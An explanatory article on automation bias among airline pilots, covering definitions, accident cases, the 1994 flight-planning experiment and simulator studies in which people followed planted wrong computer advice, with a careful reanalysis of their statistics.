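# Automation bias in airline cockpits and what it teaches about relying on automated advice

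## What is automation bias, and what advice do cockpit computers give?

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of checking for themselves. They overlook problems the computer fails to detect, and they follow its advice when it is wrong. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1990s by studying airline pilots, whose cockpit computers could by then plan a route, steer the aircraft along it and sound an alarm when it got too close to the ground. Researchers have since used the term in medicine and artificial intelligence.

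The usual definition comes from the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who in 1996 described automation bias as using automated cues as a mental shortcut instead of actively looking for information and thinking it through. The definition applies only when other evidence is available. A pilot who checks the computer's fuel estimate against the gauges before accepting it is relying on the computer but shows no bias, even if the estimate later proves wrong in a way the gauges could not have revealed. Decision aids (systems that alert people to a situation or recommend what to do, but leave the decision to them) are right most of the time, so skipping the check usually does no harm.

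Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, *Automation*, divided the resulting mistakes into omission and commission errors. In an omission error, a person fails to act on a problem because the aid did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows an aid's wrong advice without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

Airliners have a horn that sounds if the crew begins a takeoff with the wing flaps in the wrong position, but the crew is still supposed to check the flaps using a checklist. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA memorandum (Billings, 1991), cites two accidents, at Detroit and Dallas, in which the crew apparently did not make the check and the warning system gave no warning. These look like omission errors, though it is hard to be sure, because the crews may have counted on the horn or may simply have forgotten the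 checklist. Billings suggests only that reliance on a dependable device "may have affected" how they worked. Since people also miss things without computers, an omission points to automation bias only if people with an aid miss more than people without one.

A commission error can be a reasonable decision that turns out badly, as in a case from Wiener and Curry's *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980). A Texas International DC-9 was accelerating for takeoff at Denver when the control column began to shake, which warns that the wings are about to lose lift. Airspeed and nose angle were both normal, and the warning was false. The crew believed it, abandoned the takeoff at about 150 knots and ran off the end of the runway, badly damaging the aircraft and injuring some passengers. Their response fits the definition of a commission error, but Wiener and Curry thought the pilots probably had little choice,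 because they had a split second to decide and taking off in an aircraft that could not fly would have been much worse.

Some later writers use the term more loosely. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define it as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, which would include a crew that stops paying attention while the autopilot flies. The 1996 definition is narrower and easier to test, because researchers can check what other evidence the person had and whether they used it.

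### Complacency, trust, mode confusion and disuse

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Wiener and Curry describe a Pan American Boeing 707 that was cruising at 36,000 feet over the Atlantic when its autopilot disengaged without anyone noticing. The aircraft fell 30,000 feet in a steepening spiral before the crew recovered it. This lapse in monitoring did not involve bad advice. Complacency and automation bias overlap in omission errors, since a pilot who stops scanning the gauges because a light will come on shows both. They are easier to tell apart in commission errors, where the pilot attends closely to the aid and acts on it promptly but neglects everything else.

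Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, treat trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that a person or machine will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and one has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, because a pilot may trust a device and have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. They add that trust should be specific, so that confidence in one function does not extend to another that deserves less. Calibrated reliance means relying on an aid as much as its accuracy in the case at hand warrants. This standard is demanding because a pilot can judge a computer's average accuracy perfectly and still follow it when it is wrong.

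Mode confusion is a mistake about what the machine is currently set to do. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, defines a mode error as carrying out an intention in a way that suits one configuration of a device when the device is in another. Rudisill's *Crew/Automation Interaction in Space Transportation Systems* gives the standard example, the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 on its approach to Strasbourg, which killed 87 people. The crew's display read "3.3", which meant a descent angle of 3.3 degrees (about 1,000 feet per minute) in one autopilot mode but a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute in the mode that was selected. The autopilot was carrying out an instruction that the crew did not know they had given, rather than offering advice. A crash at Nagoya in 1994, which killed 264 people, also involved a struggle over control more than advice.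 The FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996) lists conflicting actions by the crew and the autopilot among the crash's causes.

The opposite failure is to ignore good advice. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley defined the terms most researchers now use. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can appear as poor monitoring or biased decisions, so it includes both complacency and automation bias. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for its effects on the people who work with it.

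Wiener and Curry describe an airliner that came in to land much too fast. Its ground proximity alarm sounded three times, but the captain carried on, crossed the start of the runway at 184 knots, 61 knots above the proper speed, and ran off the far end. Investigators attributed the accident to his complete lack of awareness of his speed and rate of descent. So although the case looks like disuse, the captain may have failed to notice the alarms rather than decided they were wrong.

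According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are the common cause of disuse, and they often happen because designers forget how rare the danger is. Suppose a hazard arises on one flight in 100,000, and an alarm catches 99 percent of hazards but also sounds on 1 percent of safe flights. Over a million flights, it will give about ten true alerts and 10,000 false ones. Pilots will learn from experience to ignore it. Automation bias is hard to treat because teaching people to doubt their computers can also cause disuse.

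### The airliner cockpit by the 1990s

Older airliners showed each quantity on its own dial, and the pilots combined the readings themselves. In the "glass cockpit" that followed, computer screens replaced many of the dials, and a flight management system (FMS) linked navigation, performance calculations and the autopilot so closely that, as Rudisill notes, it could control an entire flight. Airlines also cut the cockpit crew from three people to two.

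The US National Academies define automation as a device or system that takes over, partly or fully, a function that a person used to perform. Researchers use levels of automation to describe how much of a task the machine has taken over. It may show data, recommend an action or carry the action out. Wiener and Curry added that alarms are automation too. An autopilot takes over control and leaves the pilot to monitor the computer, whereas an alarm system monitors the pilot. Designers can automate control without automating monitoring, or the reverse.

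| System | What it does | Informs, recommends or acts | What a pilot can check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight management system (FMS) | Stores the route, calculates fuel and times, can steer the aircraft along the route | All three, depending on use | Flight plan, charts, fuel gauges, radio beacons |
| Autopilot | Holds or changes heading, height and speed | Acts | Flight instruments, the view outside |
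| Flight director | Computes steering commands and displays them to the pilot | Recommends | Flight instruments, radio-beacon indications |
| Crew alerting system (EICAS on Boeing aircraft, ECAM on Airbus) | Reports engine and system faults | Informs; ECAM also lists steps to take | Engine readings, system diagrams, noise, vibration |
| Ground proximity warning system (GPWS) | Sounds an alarm when the aircraft is dangerously close to the ground or approaching it too fast | Informs and recommends | Altimeters, charts, the view outside |
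| Collision avoidance system (TCAS) | Tracks nearby aircraft and proposes a climb or descent | Informs and recommends | Sight of the other aircraft, air traffic control |

Crews type their route into the FMS on a keypad, and its output depends on what they enter. Wiener and Curry mention a crew that entered a northern latitude as the starting point in an earlier kind of navigation computer when the aircraft was in the southern hemisphere. Neither the computer nor the crew detected the error until after takeoff, and the crew had to turn back because the system could not be reset in the air. Crews can often check such a computer with simple arithmetic. In another of Wiener and Curry's examples, an aircraft flying at 200 miles an hour is 100 miles from its destination and burns 100 gallons an hour, so it needs 50 gallons for the remaining half hour. If the gauges show 40, it will not reach its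 destination, even if the computer predicts that it will.

The flight director helps at a different point in the pilot's task, turning a decision about where the aircraft should go into steering commands. This spares the pilot a good deal of mental work. Human-factors specialists call it a command display, meaning one that shows the pilot what to do. An altimeter is a status display, which shows what is happening and leaves the pilot to work out the response. A pilot can follow a command display accurately with only a vague idea of the situation.

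Cockpit warnings had multiplied before crew alerting systems arrived. Wiener and Curry counted 188 warnings and cautions on the Boeing 707 and 455 on the later 747. For years, designers' main policy had been to add a device for whatever condition had figured in the last serious accident. EICAS and ECAM gathered the alerts onto screens and ranked them, but they could still report only faults that somebody had thought to include. This weakness is called brittleness, a system's tendency to fail in situations its designers did not anticipate or model. The evidence in the right-hand column of the table is also not always independent of the alert, since an alert and a gauge may draw on the same faulty sensor.

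Billings stresses that the ground and collision warnings are advisory, meaning they alert the pilots and do not fly the escape manoeuvre. But a crew in cloud can see nothing through the window and may have only seconds to act, so stopping to verify a GPWS alarm may be the worst thing to do. Accidents in which crews flew sound aircraft into the ground fell sharply after Congress required GPWS in the mid-1970s, though pilots complained about its false alarms.

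Billings also noticed a change in how crews used some of their warnings. Manufacturers had installed altitude alerts and takeoff-configuration horns as backups in case a pilot missed a step. Incident reports suggested that after the devices had worked reliably for a long time, crews came to use them as the main way of finding out that they had missed one.

### Worries that came before the term

Wiener and Curry had already asked in 1980 when pilots come to use a backup alarm as their main one. They questioned the hope that engineers could automate away human error, and suggested that cockpit automation might already have passed its best point. One accident illustrates their concern. Some propeller aircraft carried a device that sensed a loss of engine power at takeoff and turned that engine's propeller blades edge-on to the wind, to stop a flustered crew from shutting down the wrong engine.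 On a Swift Aire flight from Los Angeles, a broken hose triggered the device on a healthy right engine. The crew then shut down the left engine, the only one still driving the aircraft, and it came down in the Pacific with loss of life.

Wiener and Curry also worried that pilots were losing flying skill. Instructors told them that copilots from highly automated wide-body jets had lost some of that skill by the time they trained as captains on simpler aircraft, and one training manager had doubled the route training such pilots received. Wiener and Curry acknowledged, however, that no accident report had yet named lost flying skill as a contributing factor. Billings, looking back over ten years of highly automated two-pilot airliners, found that US accident rates had held level or declined.

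In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, observed that designers of automated systems think human operators are unreliable, yet leave them the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. One of these tasks is taking over when the machine fails. Skills fade without use, a process now called deskilling, so the operator is out of practice when the job calls for more skill than usual. Another task is watching for failures. Bainbridge cited laboratory work showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

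A good automatic controller can also hide a problem by correcting for it until the controller reaches its limit. In 1985, two years after Bainbridge made this point, a China Airlines 747 lost power in one engine while flying on autopilot. The autopilot compensated until it reached the limit of its control. The aircraft went into an uncontrolled dive before the pilot disengaged the automation and recovered.

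She argues that if a computer takes more factors into account than a person can, and does it faster, the person cannot confirm in real time that it has decided correctly and can only judge whether the answer looks acceptable. Wiener and Curry had raised a similar practical problem with the example of a captain who must divert to another airport and has to weigh the weather, runway length, fuel, terrain and passenger facilities. They expected the pilot to keep making the decision, but could not say whether the computer should only work out the alternatives or also suggest a "best" one. In 1994, an experiment on flight planning tried versions of both on airline pilots.

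## What did the 1994 flight-planning experiment show?

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) reports an experiment in which 30 airline pilots used a computer to plan routes around bad weather. The computer did more of the planning for some pilots than for others. In one of the four problems, the computer's plan was poor. Four of the ten pilots who were shown that plan without asking for it chose it, compared with one of the ten who had to draw their own routes. That comparison involves only 20 pilots, but other parts of the experiment give firmer evidence about how a ready-made plan changes a pilot's thinking.

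An airliner rarely follows its original flight plan exactly. Storms grow or drift, airports close and passengers fall ill. The crew then work out a change with air traffic controllers and the airline's dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. They trade off safety, fuel, time and passenger comfort. Aircraft mostly fly along "jet routes" that connect fixed navigation points, so a detour around a storm is a series of choices about which point to fly to next.

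The researchers had first analysed how five airline crews handled such problems in a simulator, as Smith, Layton and McCoy explain in *Graphical Interfaces for Cooperative Planning Systems*. They then built a test bed on a Macintosh with two screens. One screen showed a map of the United States, on which the pilot could display radar, cloud, fronts and winds, either current or forecast an hour ahead. The other listed each leg of a route with its expected turbulence, and compared up to four routes by arrival time, fuel remaining and distance.

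All 30 pilots had access to the same data, but they worked with three versions of the planning tool:

- **Sketching.** The pilot drew a route by clicking on one navigation point after another, and the computer filled in the fuel, times and best altitudes.
- **On request.** The pilot could still sketch, but could also set a maximum for turbulence and rain and have the computer find the shortest route within those limits.
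- **Automatic.** The pilot had both tools, and the computer also displayed a route at the start of each case, one that avoided all forecast turbulence and rain. The experimenters told these pilots that they could accept it, keep the original route or develop their own.

The pilots were all men, came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially. Layton and colleagues randomly assigned ten pilots to each version, trained them for about half of a three-hour session, and asked them to think aloud as they worked. Neither flying experience nor familiarity with computers was apparently related to how well they did.

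### Case 3: Cheyenne to San Antonio

In the third case, the aircraft has just left Cheyenne for San Antonio, and thunderstorms are scattered across its path. Their tops range from 28,000 to 43,000 feet, and one of the tallest is directly on the planned route. The aircraft cannot climb above 33,000 feet, so the pilot has to go around that storm to the west or east. The storms are forecast to move north and slightly east.

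The computer found a riskier route when its weather limits were stricter. When a pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain, it found a western route. When the limits allowed no turbulence or rain, the default in the automatic version, it found an eastern route that ran between two large, severe storms and very close to where the forecast placed an intense one. Summer thunderstorms in Texas are volatile, and these two could have grown and merged. The computer ignored that possibility because it treated the forecast as certain, so it counted a route that narrowly missed a predicted storm as clear.

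This is an example of brittleness. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997), a later paper on the same test bed, lists several ways it can arise. Designers may fail to foresee a situation, or foresee it but misjudge what the system will do. They may make a mistake in building what they intended. Or they may knowingly use a simplified model to save money or time, or because the technology allows nothing better. Treating forecasts as certain looks most like deliberate simplification. An earlier report on the pilot experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues' *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, had listed weather uncertainty among the things a description of the planning problem needs to include. The weather in Case 3 came from real records, and the researchers picked it because the computer's answer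 was poor.

One of the ten pilots in the sketching group chose the eastern route, compared with three of ten in the on-request group and four of ten in the automatic group.

Layton and colleagues report no significance test for these choices, but Fisher's exact test can compare the four of ten pilots in one group with the one of ten in the other. Suppose the version made no difference, and five of these 20 pilots would have chosen the eastern route whichever group they were in. There are 15,504 ways to pick five pilots out of 20, and 4,704 of them put at least four of the five in the same group. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 30 percent of the time (two-sided p = 0.30), far above the usual 5 percent threshold. Combining the on-request and automatic groups, which gives seven of 20 against one of ten, lowers p only to about 0.21.

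The automatic proposal may still have had an effect. Four acceptances in a group of ten pilots are compatible with a true acceptance rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. To have a good chance of detecting a real difference between 10 and 40 percent, the researchers would have needed 30 to 40 pilots per group.

Some accounts have made the result sound stronger than it is. According to the abstract of the earlier report, one design "caused four times as many pilots" to accept a poor plan. The ratio is correct, but the difference was only three pilots. Layton and colleagues end their paper by citing a design's ability to induce 40 percent of pilots to select a poor plan. But one of the ten pilots who received no suggestion chose the same route, so the design may not account for all four pilots in that 40 percent. Across the three groups, eight of the 30 pilots chose that route.

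### Firmer evidence from Case 1

The differences were much clearer in the first case, although nobody in it made a bad decision. Five minutes into a flight from Portland to Northbrook, a solid line of thunderstorms blocked the way. All 30 pilots went north of it. The computer's route passed close to the storm and turned towards the destination early, which saved fuel. Nine of the ten pilots in both the on-request group and the automatic group chose it. Only two of the ten sketchers did, and six stayed farther north. Layton and colleagues calculated that the probability of such differences arising by chance was below 0.004.

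The sketchers also considered more possibilities. Four of them drew routes both north and south of the storm, which none of the other 20 pilots did. Six sketchers tried more than one specific route, compared with one pilot in each of the other groups. Both differences were statistically significant.

Layton and colleagues traced the choice of route to a point partway along the detour, where a pilot sketching a route had to decide whether to begin turning south or continue past the storm. To pick the next navigation point, he had to zoom in, and the enlarged map showed that the shorter leg ran close to the storm's forecast position. This led pilots to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One wondered aloud about the storm moving farther north, and another looked at how much farther north he could go.

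Most pilots with a ready-made route never faced that decision. They looked at the whole route on a map of the country, saw that it cleared the storm and accepted it. Only five of the ten pilots in the automatic group displayed the jet routes, while every pilot in the sketching group did.

All the routes in Case 1 were reasonable, so the case shows that a ready-made plan changes what pilots look at and think about, but not that it makes their decisions worse. The researchers had predicted that pilots with automatic suggestions would think less about uncertain forecasts, but had not noticed that the prediction applied to this case. That oversight gave them reason to take the effect seriously, since they had, in their words, "unintentionally mimicked the behavior of the subjects in the automatic version".

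### What the pilots gained from the computer

In the second case, a flight from Oakland to Joliet meets another line of storms. The southern storm looks smaller, but there are headwinds to the south and tailwinds to the north. Four of the ten sketchers chose a southern route, which used about 3 percent more fuel and took about eight minutes longer than the northern one. Nine of the ten pilots in the on-request group and all ten in the automatic group chose the northern route.

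Three sketchers and seven of the on-request pilots never displayed the winds. The on-request group checked less than the sketchers but got a better answer because the computer had found the northern route for them.

The evidence for this benefit is also weaker than the reported p-value of 0.044 suggests. Layton and colleagues used a chi-square test, which is unreliable when so few pilots make a given choice, and an exact test on the same numbers gives about 0.09. It would be inconsistent to dismiss the harm in Case 3 as noise and treat the saving in Case 2 as established.

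Sketching had other drawbacks. In Case 1, two sketchers left the original route later than they should have, which used more fuel. In Case 3, one sketcher went east around the entire storm system and used 24 percent more fuel than the western route. Two others each made six attempts before settling on a route, and a crew in the air may not have time for that. So not all nine sketchers who avoided the computer's eastern route in Case 3 found a good route.

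The fourth case, from Albuquerque to New Orleans, involves a single storm near Dallas moving slowly northeast. The northern route is slightly quicker, but it breaks pilots' rule of thumb to pass upwind of a thunderstorm. The southern route burns 368 pounds more fuel, about 2 percent, and takes three minutes longer. A third of the pilots thought the extra margin was worth the added fuel and time. The groups did not differ significantly, perhaps because there were only a few plausible routes.

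The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group chose the computer's route or, in Cases 2 and 4, a route on the same side of the storm.

| Case | The computer's route | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portland to Northbrook | Close around the north of the storm; reasonable | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2. Oakland to Joliet | North, with tailwinds; the better side | 6 | 9 | 10 |
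| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | East, between two severe storms; poor | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | North; quicker, but in the storm's path | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The pilots liked the system. One of them said approvingly that using it was "like delegating responsibility".

The table doesn't show whether an airline would be better off with such a computer. That depends on how often the computer's proposals are poor, which the experiment couldn't measure because the researchers chose the cases. The order of the cases may also have affected the results. The automatic group reached Case 3 after two cases in which the computer had suggested a sensible route, so these pilots had some reason to trust it by then. Layton and colleagues did not vary the order, so they could not measure its effect.

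Pilots who chose the eastern route might still have avoided a storm on a real flight. In the experiment, the pilots worked alone at a desk, without a copilot, dispatcher or controller to question the plan, and they never had to fly it. A real crew can change course again as the weather develops. One on-request pilot chose a western route in Case 3 expecting to be able to do this.

### Why the researchers disliked the word "overreliance"

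Records of what the pilots did in Case 3 show that nine of the ten automatic pilots worked out routes on more than one side of the storms, compared with five sketchers and three on-request pilots, a statistically significant difference. At least three of the four automatic pilots who accepted the poor route must therefore have worked out an alternative first, so their choice can't be explained by their trusting the computer and not looking any further.

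One of them compared the computer's eastern route with the original one before looking at the weather. He then sketched a western route and checked its turbulence. The forecast showed moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet over the last third of the flight, so he rejected that route and took the eastern one. In the debriefing, he said he would prefer to go west.

Several pilots in the automatic group reasoned in this way. Layton and colleagues compare it to what the psychologist Amos Tversky called elimination by aspects, in which a person discards an option because it fails on one criterion, without weighing it as a whole against the alternatives. Once the pilots had discarded the western route, they had no other plan of their own and accepted the computer's by default. They showed no sign of considering how reliable the forecast was around the eastern route. The display showed the western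 route's fault but not the eastern route's main one, because the computer could not represent the chance that a forecast was wrong.

The one sketcher who chose the eastern route reasoned similarly, without any suggestion from the computer. He picked each navigation point by asking which next leg kept him farther from the nearest storm, and never compared the eastern and western routes as wholes. He was also looking at the forecast map while planning the first part of the flight, although the current weather mattered for that part. The forecast showed storms south of Pueblo that were not there yet, which probably influenced his choice. He too said afterwards that the western route was clearly better.

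His case does not fit well with the common view that people will catch a computer's mistakes if designers give them more of the work, a view Layton and colleagues call too simplistic. Sketching was associated with fewer poor plans in Case 3, but it did not protect people from using a bad method to compare routes.

They called "overreliance" and "overtrust" "rather shallow labels" that restate the result and give a designer nothing to change, though they didn't deny that pilots given automatic suggestions relied on the computer too much. The account of Case 1 is more useful because it identifies a decision that pilots sketching their own routes had to make, the map they needed for it and the doubt that the map raised. Based on that account, a designer could have the computer display the best route on each side of a storm, for example, so that the pilot has to look at the weather to choose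 between them. Layton and colleagues also proposed a warning when a suggested route passes too close to a developing storm. They cautioned that pilots might fixate on the set of routes the computer offered. The experiment tested none of these remedies.

The four pilots made commission errors, but they may not have shown automation bias under a strict reading of the 1996 definition, which postdates the experiment. The definition describes a mental shortcut, and most of these pilots searched for more information. They seem to have judged the alternatives more strictly than the computer's proposal. If so, telling pilots to check more might not have helped unless it also led them to examine the proposal as critically as they examined their own routes.

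### Dispatchers and the timing of advice

The researchers repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, a valuable group to test because planning routes is a large part of their job. A companion report, which shares the main title *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* with the 1994 paper, describes the procedure as identical.

The 1997 paper by Smith, McCoy and Layton considers the pilots and dispatchers together. The usual safeguard against brittleness is to keep a person "in the loop" and leave the final decision to them. The paper concludes that this safeguard can fail if the computer makes its recommendation early in the person's own thinking, because the recommendation influences how the person sees the situation as well as which plan they prefer. The abstract gives no separate count of the dispatchers who chose the poor route, so it supports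 the direction of the pilots' result but doesn't make its size more precise.

The pilots' figures also leave it unclear how much the timing mattered. On-request pilots could study the weather before asking for a route, while automatic pilots had one in front of them from the start. If seeing a recommendation early were especially harmful, the two groups should have differed, but their figures were nearly the same, at nine and nine in Case 1 and three and four in Case 3. The large difference in Case 1 was between pilots who could get a route from the computer and pilots who could not. Perhaps many on-request pilots asked so soon that both groups saw a route at about the same time. A proper test would give everyone the same advice and vary only when they saw it.

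Hayes, Larson and Ravinder ran something close to that test in their paper *Weasel*. They say the flight-planning work found that the computer's bad plans did less harm when people explored the problem first, and they wanted to know whether this held elsewhere. Weasel is a program that generates possible enemy battle plans for military planners. In one of three scenarios, it was brittle and left out every plan in which the enemy defended all the approaches. Eighteen planners worked on the scenarios, sometimes seeing Weasel's plans first and sometimes only after drawing up their own.

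Making their own plans first did not visibly protect the planners. Of the five who repeated Weasel's omission, four had already produced their own plans. Two of the study's three procedures began that way, so we would expect about four out of five even if the order made no difference. The numbers are tiny, and the paper gives the count as three planners in one place and five in another. Weasel's mistake was also milder than the flight planner's. The planners' work on the brittle scenario was no worse on average with Weasel than without it, and Hayes and colleagues suggest that an incomplete list of options may be less dangerous than a single risky plan.

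More recently, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, varied the kind of help that pilots got first. They gave 32 professional pilots a series of emergencies that required choosing another airport to land at. One version of their AI system recommended up to three airports once the emergency began. Another made no recommendations but marked possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, throughout the flight. A third gave these hints during normal flight and added recommendations in an emergency, and a baseline had no AI. They found that the continuous hints helped pilots think beyond the system's limits, and that pilots decided faster when they had both hints and recommendations. This fits the idea that advice narrows people's thinking less when they are already engaged with the problem, though these pilots had the AI's help during that earlier stage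 too.

Airlines now use software much like the automatic version of the 1994 test bed. Flyways, made by Airspace Intelligence, sends dispatchers unprompted suggestions for better routes while they are planning. In a six-month trial at Alaska Airlines that began in mid-2020, dispatchers accepted 32 percent of the suggestions, according to the magazine Aerospace America. They were not approving everything, but the acceptance rate can't show whether they turned down the right suggestions. Judging that requires knowing which suggestions were wrong, so researchers running later cockpit simulations planted the errors themselves.

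## How often did people follow wrong advice in simulators?

In three simulator experiments published between 1992 and 1999, people followed a computer's wrong advice at least 65 percent of the time, and in one of them nearly every pilot did. The experimenters planted the errors and left correct information elsewhere on the displays, so they could tell when someone followed advice that checking would have shown to be wrong. Two of the experiments tested pilots and the third tested students. A less well-known finding from the third is that students with the faulty computer got more right overall than students without one.

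### The engine-fire checklist

US accident investigators cited improper use of checklists in several accident reports between 1988 and 1990. One proposed remedy was an electronic checklist that keeps track of skipped items. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) warned that such systems might solve some problems and create others. They tested pilots in a simulated engine emergency.

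*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that when an electronic checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, 75 percent did so, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. Among pilots with a paper checklist, 25 percent made the same mistake. Even if the two groups were otherwise alike, the electronic checklist accounts for only about two-thirds of the errors among pilots who used it.

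Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the same percentages but refers only to shutting down "an engine". The difference matters because a twin-engined airliner can still fly on one engine after a needless shutdown, but a crew that shuts down the healthy engine during an engine fire has only the burning one left.

Neither account gives the number of pilots, and the percentages mean little without it. If the result was three of four against one of four, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. If it was 15 of 20 against five of 20, the figure would be about 0.4 percent.

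### The false fire alert

In an experiment that Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues published in 1998, airline pilots who already flew computerised cockpits missed 55 percent of the planted automation failures. Jovchevski and colleagues note that more experienced pilots made more of these omission errors. This is only a correlation, but it fits Billings's observation that crews come to depend on a backup device after it has worked well for years.

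The best-known part of the experiment involved a false warning of an engine fire. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Beforehand, the experimenters reminded the pilots that five other indicators could help them confirm an engine fire. When the crew alerting system (EICAS) displayed the false warning during the flight, nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that an EICAS message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

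The pilots seem to have broken their own rule, but many did not think they had. When explaining their decision, 67 percent recalled supporting signs of fire that had not been there. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this "phantom memory". She suggests that experience can work against pilots here, because they tend to see what they expect to see.

It isn't clear when the false memories formed, since the pilots described the signs only after they had acted. They may have misread the displays during the flight, in which case telling them to check would not have helped much, because they would have "seen" a fire. Or they may have filled in the details later to make sense of what they had done, which would suggest that they skipped the check. In that case, a habit of reading each indicator aloud to a colleague might have stopped them from acting. Either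 way, a pilot's account of why he believed an alert is poor evidence of what he looked at, which is a problem for incident reporting systems that depend on such accounts.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people follow a computer without consulting the evidence against it, from strong automation bias, in which people know of that evidence and follow the computer anyway. Phantom memory also complicates this distinction. A pilot who falsely remembers a second sign of fire may fit neither category, because he thinks the evidence agreed with the computer.

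Each of these pilots faced only one false fire alert, and fire is among the most frightening warnings a pilot can get. They might have been slower to act on a false message about a fuel pump. They might also have shut down the engine for an old-fashioned fire bell. If so, the experiment shows how pilots respond to fire warnings of any kind and is weaker evidence about how much they rely on computers.

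### Eighty students, with and without an aid

The 55 percent figure doesn't show how many of the failures the pilots would have caught without a computer. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) addressed this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* by giving an aid to only half of their 80 participants, who were undergraduates earning course credit. Skitka's report to NASA describes the experiment in detail.

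The students sat at a desktop computer running NASA software that simulates an airline pilot's monitoring and tracking tasks. Its screen had four parts. In one, the student used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target. This task needed the most constant attention. In another, a square representing the aircraft crossed a map, and the student had to press a button each time it reached a marker. A third part showed four gauges. Whenever one entered its red zone, the student had ten seconds to press the matching button, or a reset button if three gauges went red at once. The fourth part displayed the aid's messages, which announced events and recommended a response. Half the students received no messages.

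Each student faced 100 events over eight runs, lasting a little more than an hour in total. The aid failed to announce six of the events, and six other times it made a recommendation that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters told students who had the aid that it was imperfect but that their instruments were always right, so the sensible policy was to follow the instruments whenever the two disagreed.

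Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events and caught 97 percent. Students with the aid missed 2.44 and caught 59 percent. This is good evidence that the aid caused omission errors, because both groups faced the same events on the same screen and differed only in whether they had the aid.

Students followed the aid's wrong recommendations an average of 3.92 times out of six, or 65 percent of the time. This average does not describe a typical student very well, because students varied a lot. Of the 39 students in this part of the analysis, nine followed all six wrong recommendations, nine followed five, and ten followed two or fewer.

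Skitka's report also gives 65 percent as the accuracy with which students with the aid responded to the unannounced events. That can't be right if they missed an average of 2.44 out of six, or about 41 percent, which is also the share given in Aviation Today. The 65 percent is probably a slip, since it is also the rate at which students followed wrong recommendations.

The students underestimated the aid, so exaggerated faith in it does not explain their errors. It announced 94 percent of events, but they guessed on average that it had announced about 81 percent, and they underestimated the accuracy of its recommendations by a similar amount. They still relied on it for much of their checking. The aid did not noticeably free them for other work. Their tracking was no better than that of students without it, and they found the session just as difficult.

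### When would the students have been better off without it?

Over all 100 events, people with the aid averaged 88.67 correct responses and people without it averaged 83.68, a difference that is narrowly statistically significant. Skitka and colleagues summarise the experiment by saying that people without the aid outperformed people with it, which is true for the events the aid got wrong but not overall.

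We can separate the aid's benefit from its harm by subtracting the 88 events on which it was right from the totals in the NASA report. That leaves the 12 events on which it was silent or wrong.

| What the aid did | Number of events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave correct advice | 88 | 83.03 (94%) | 71.85 (82%) |
| Was silent or gave wrong advice | 12 | 5.64 (47%) | 11.83 (99%) |
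| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Having the aid raised a student's chance of responding correctly by about 12.7 percentage points when it was right, and lowered it by about 51.6 points when it was not. Let *p* be the share of events on which the aid fails. The benefit and the harm cancel out when

12.7 × (1 − *p*) = 51.6 × *p*,

which gives a *p* of about 0.20. On these figures, students would do better without the aid if it failed on more than roughly 20 percent of events. In the experiment it failed on 12 percent.

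This break-even point is only illustrative, because the two kinds of event were not equally hard. Students without the aid got 99 percent of the 12 events right but only 82 percent of the other 88. Lenient scoring may partly explain this gap, since any response to an unannounced event, even the wrong one, counted as noticing it. If these students had also got only 82 percent of the 12 right, the break-even point would be about 27 percent. People would probably also rely less on an aid that failed that often, which would raise the break-even point further.

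The calculation also treats every mistake as equally serious, which no airline would do. Suppose the aid failed on only one event in 1,000 and everything else stayed the same. Over 1,000 events, it would prevent about 127 errors and cause about half an error. The students would still be better off with it unless each error it caused was around 250 times as serious as each one it prevented. A difference that large is unlikely if the aid causes forgotten button presses, but it may be plausible if the aid causes a needless engine shutdown. The seriousness of the errors could therefore matter more than their number.

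### Repeating the tests

Skitka's report describes a second experiment in which 144 students did the same task, alone or in pairs, all with the aid. On average they missed 1.85 of the six events it failed to announce (31 percent) and followed 3.25 of its six wrong recommendations (54 percent). Both rates are lower than in the first experiment, perhaps because this one also tested training and other remedies. A related NASA simulation with two-pilot crews also found automation bias, and Mosier reports that phantom memories recurred in a study of pilots published in 2001. The same small group of researchers ran all of these studies, so they are less independent than their number suggests.

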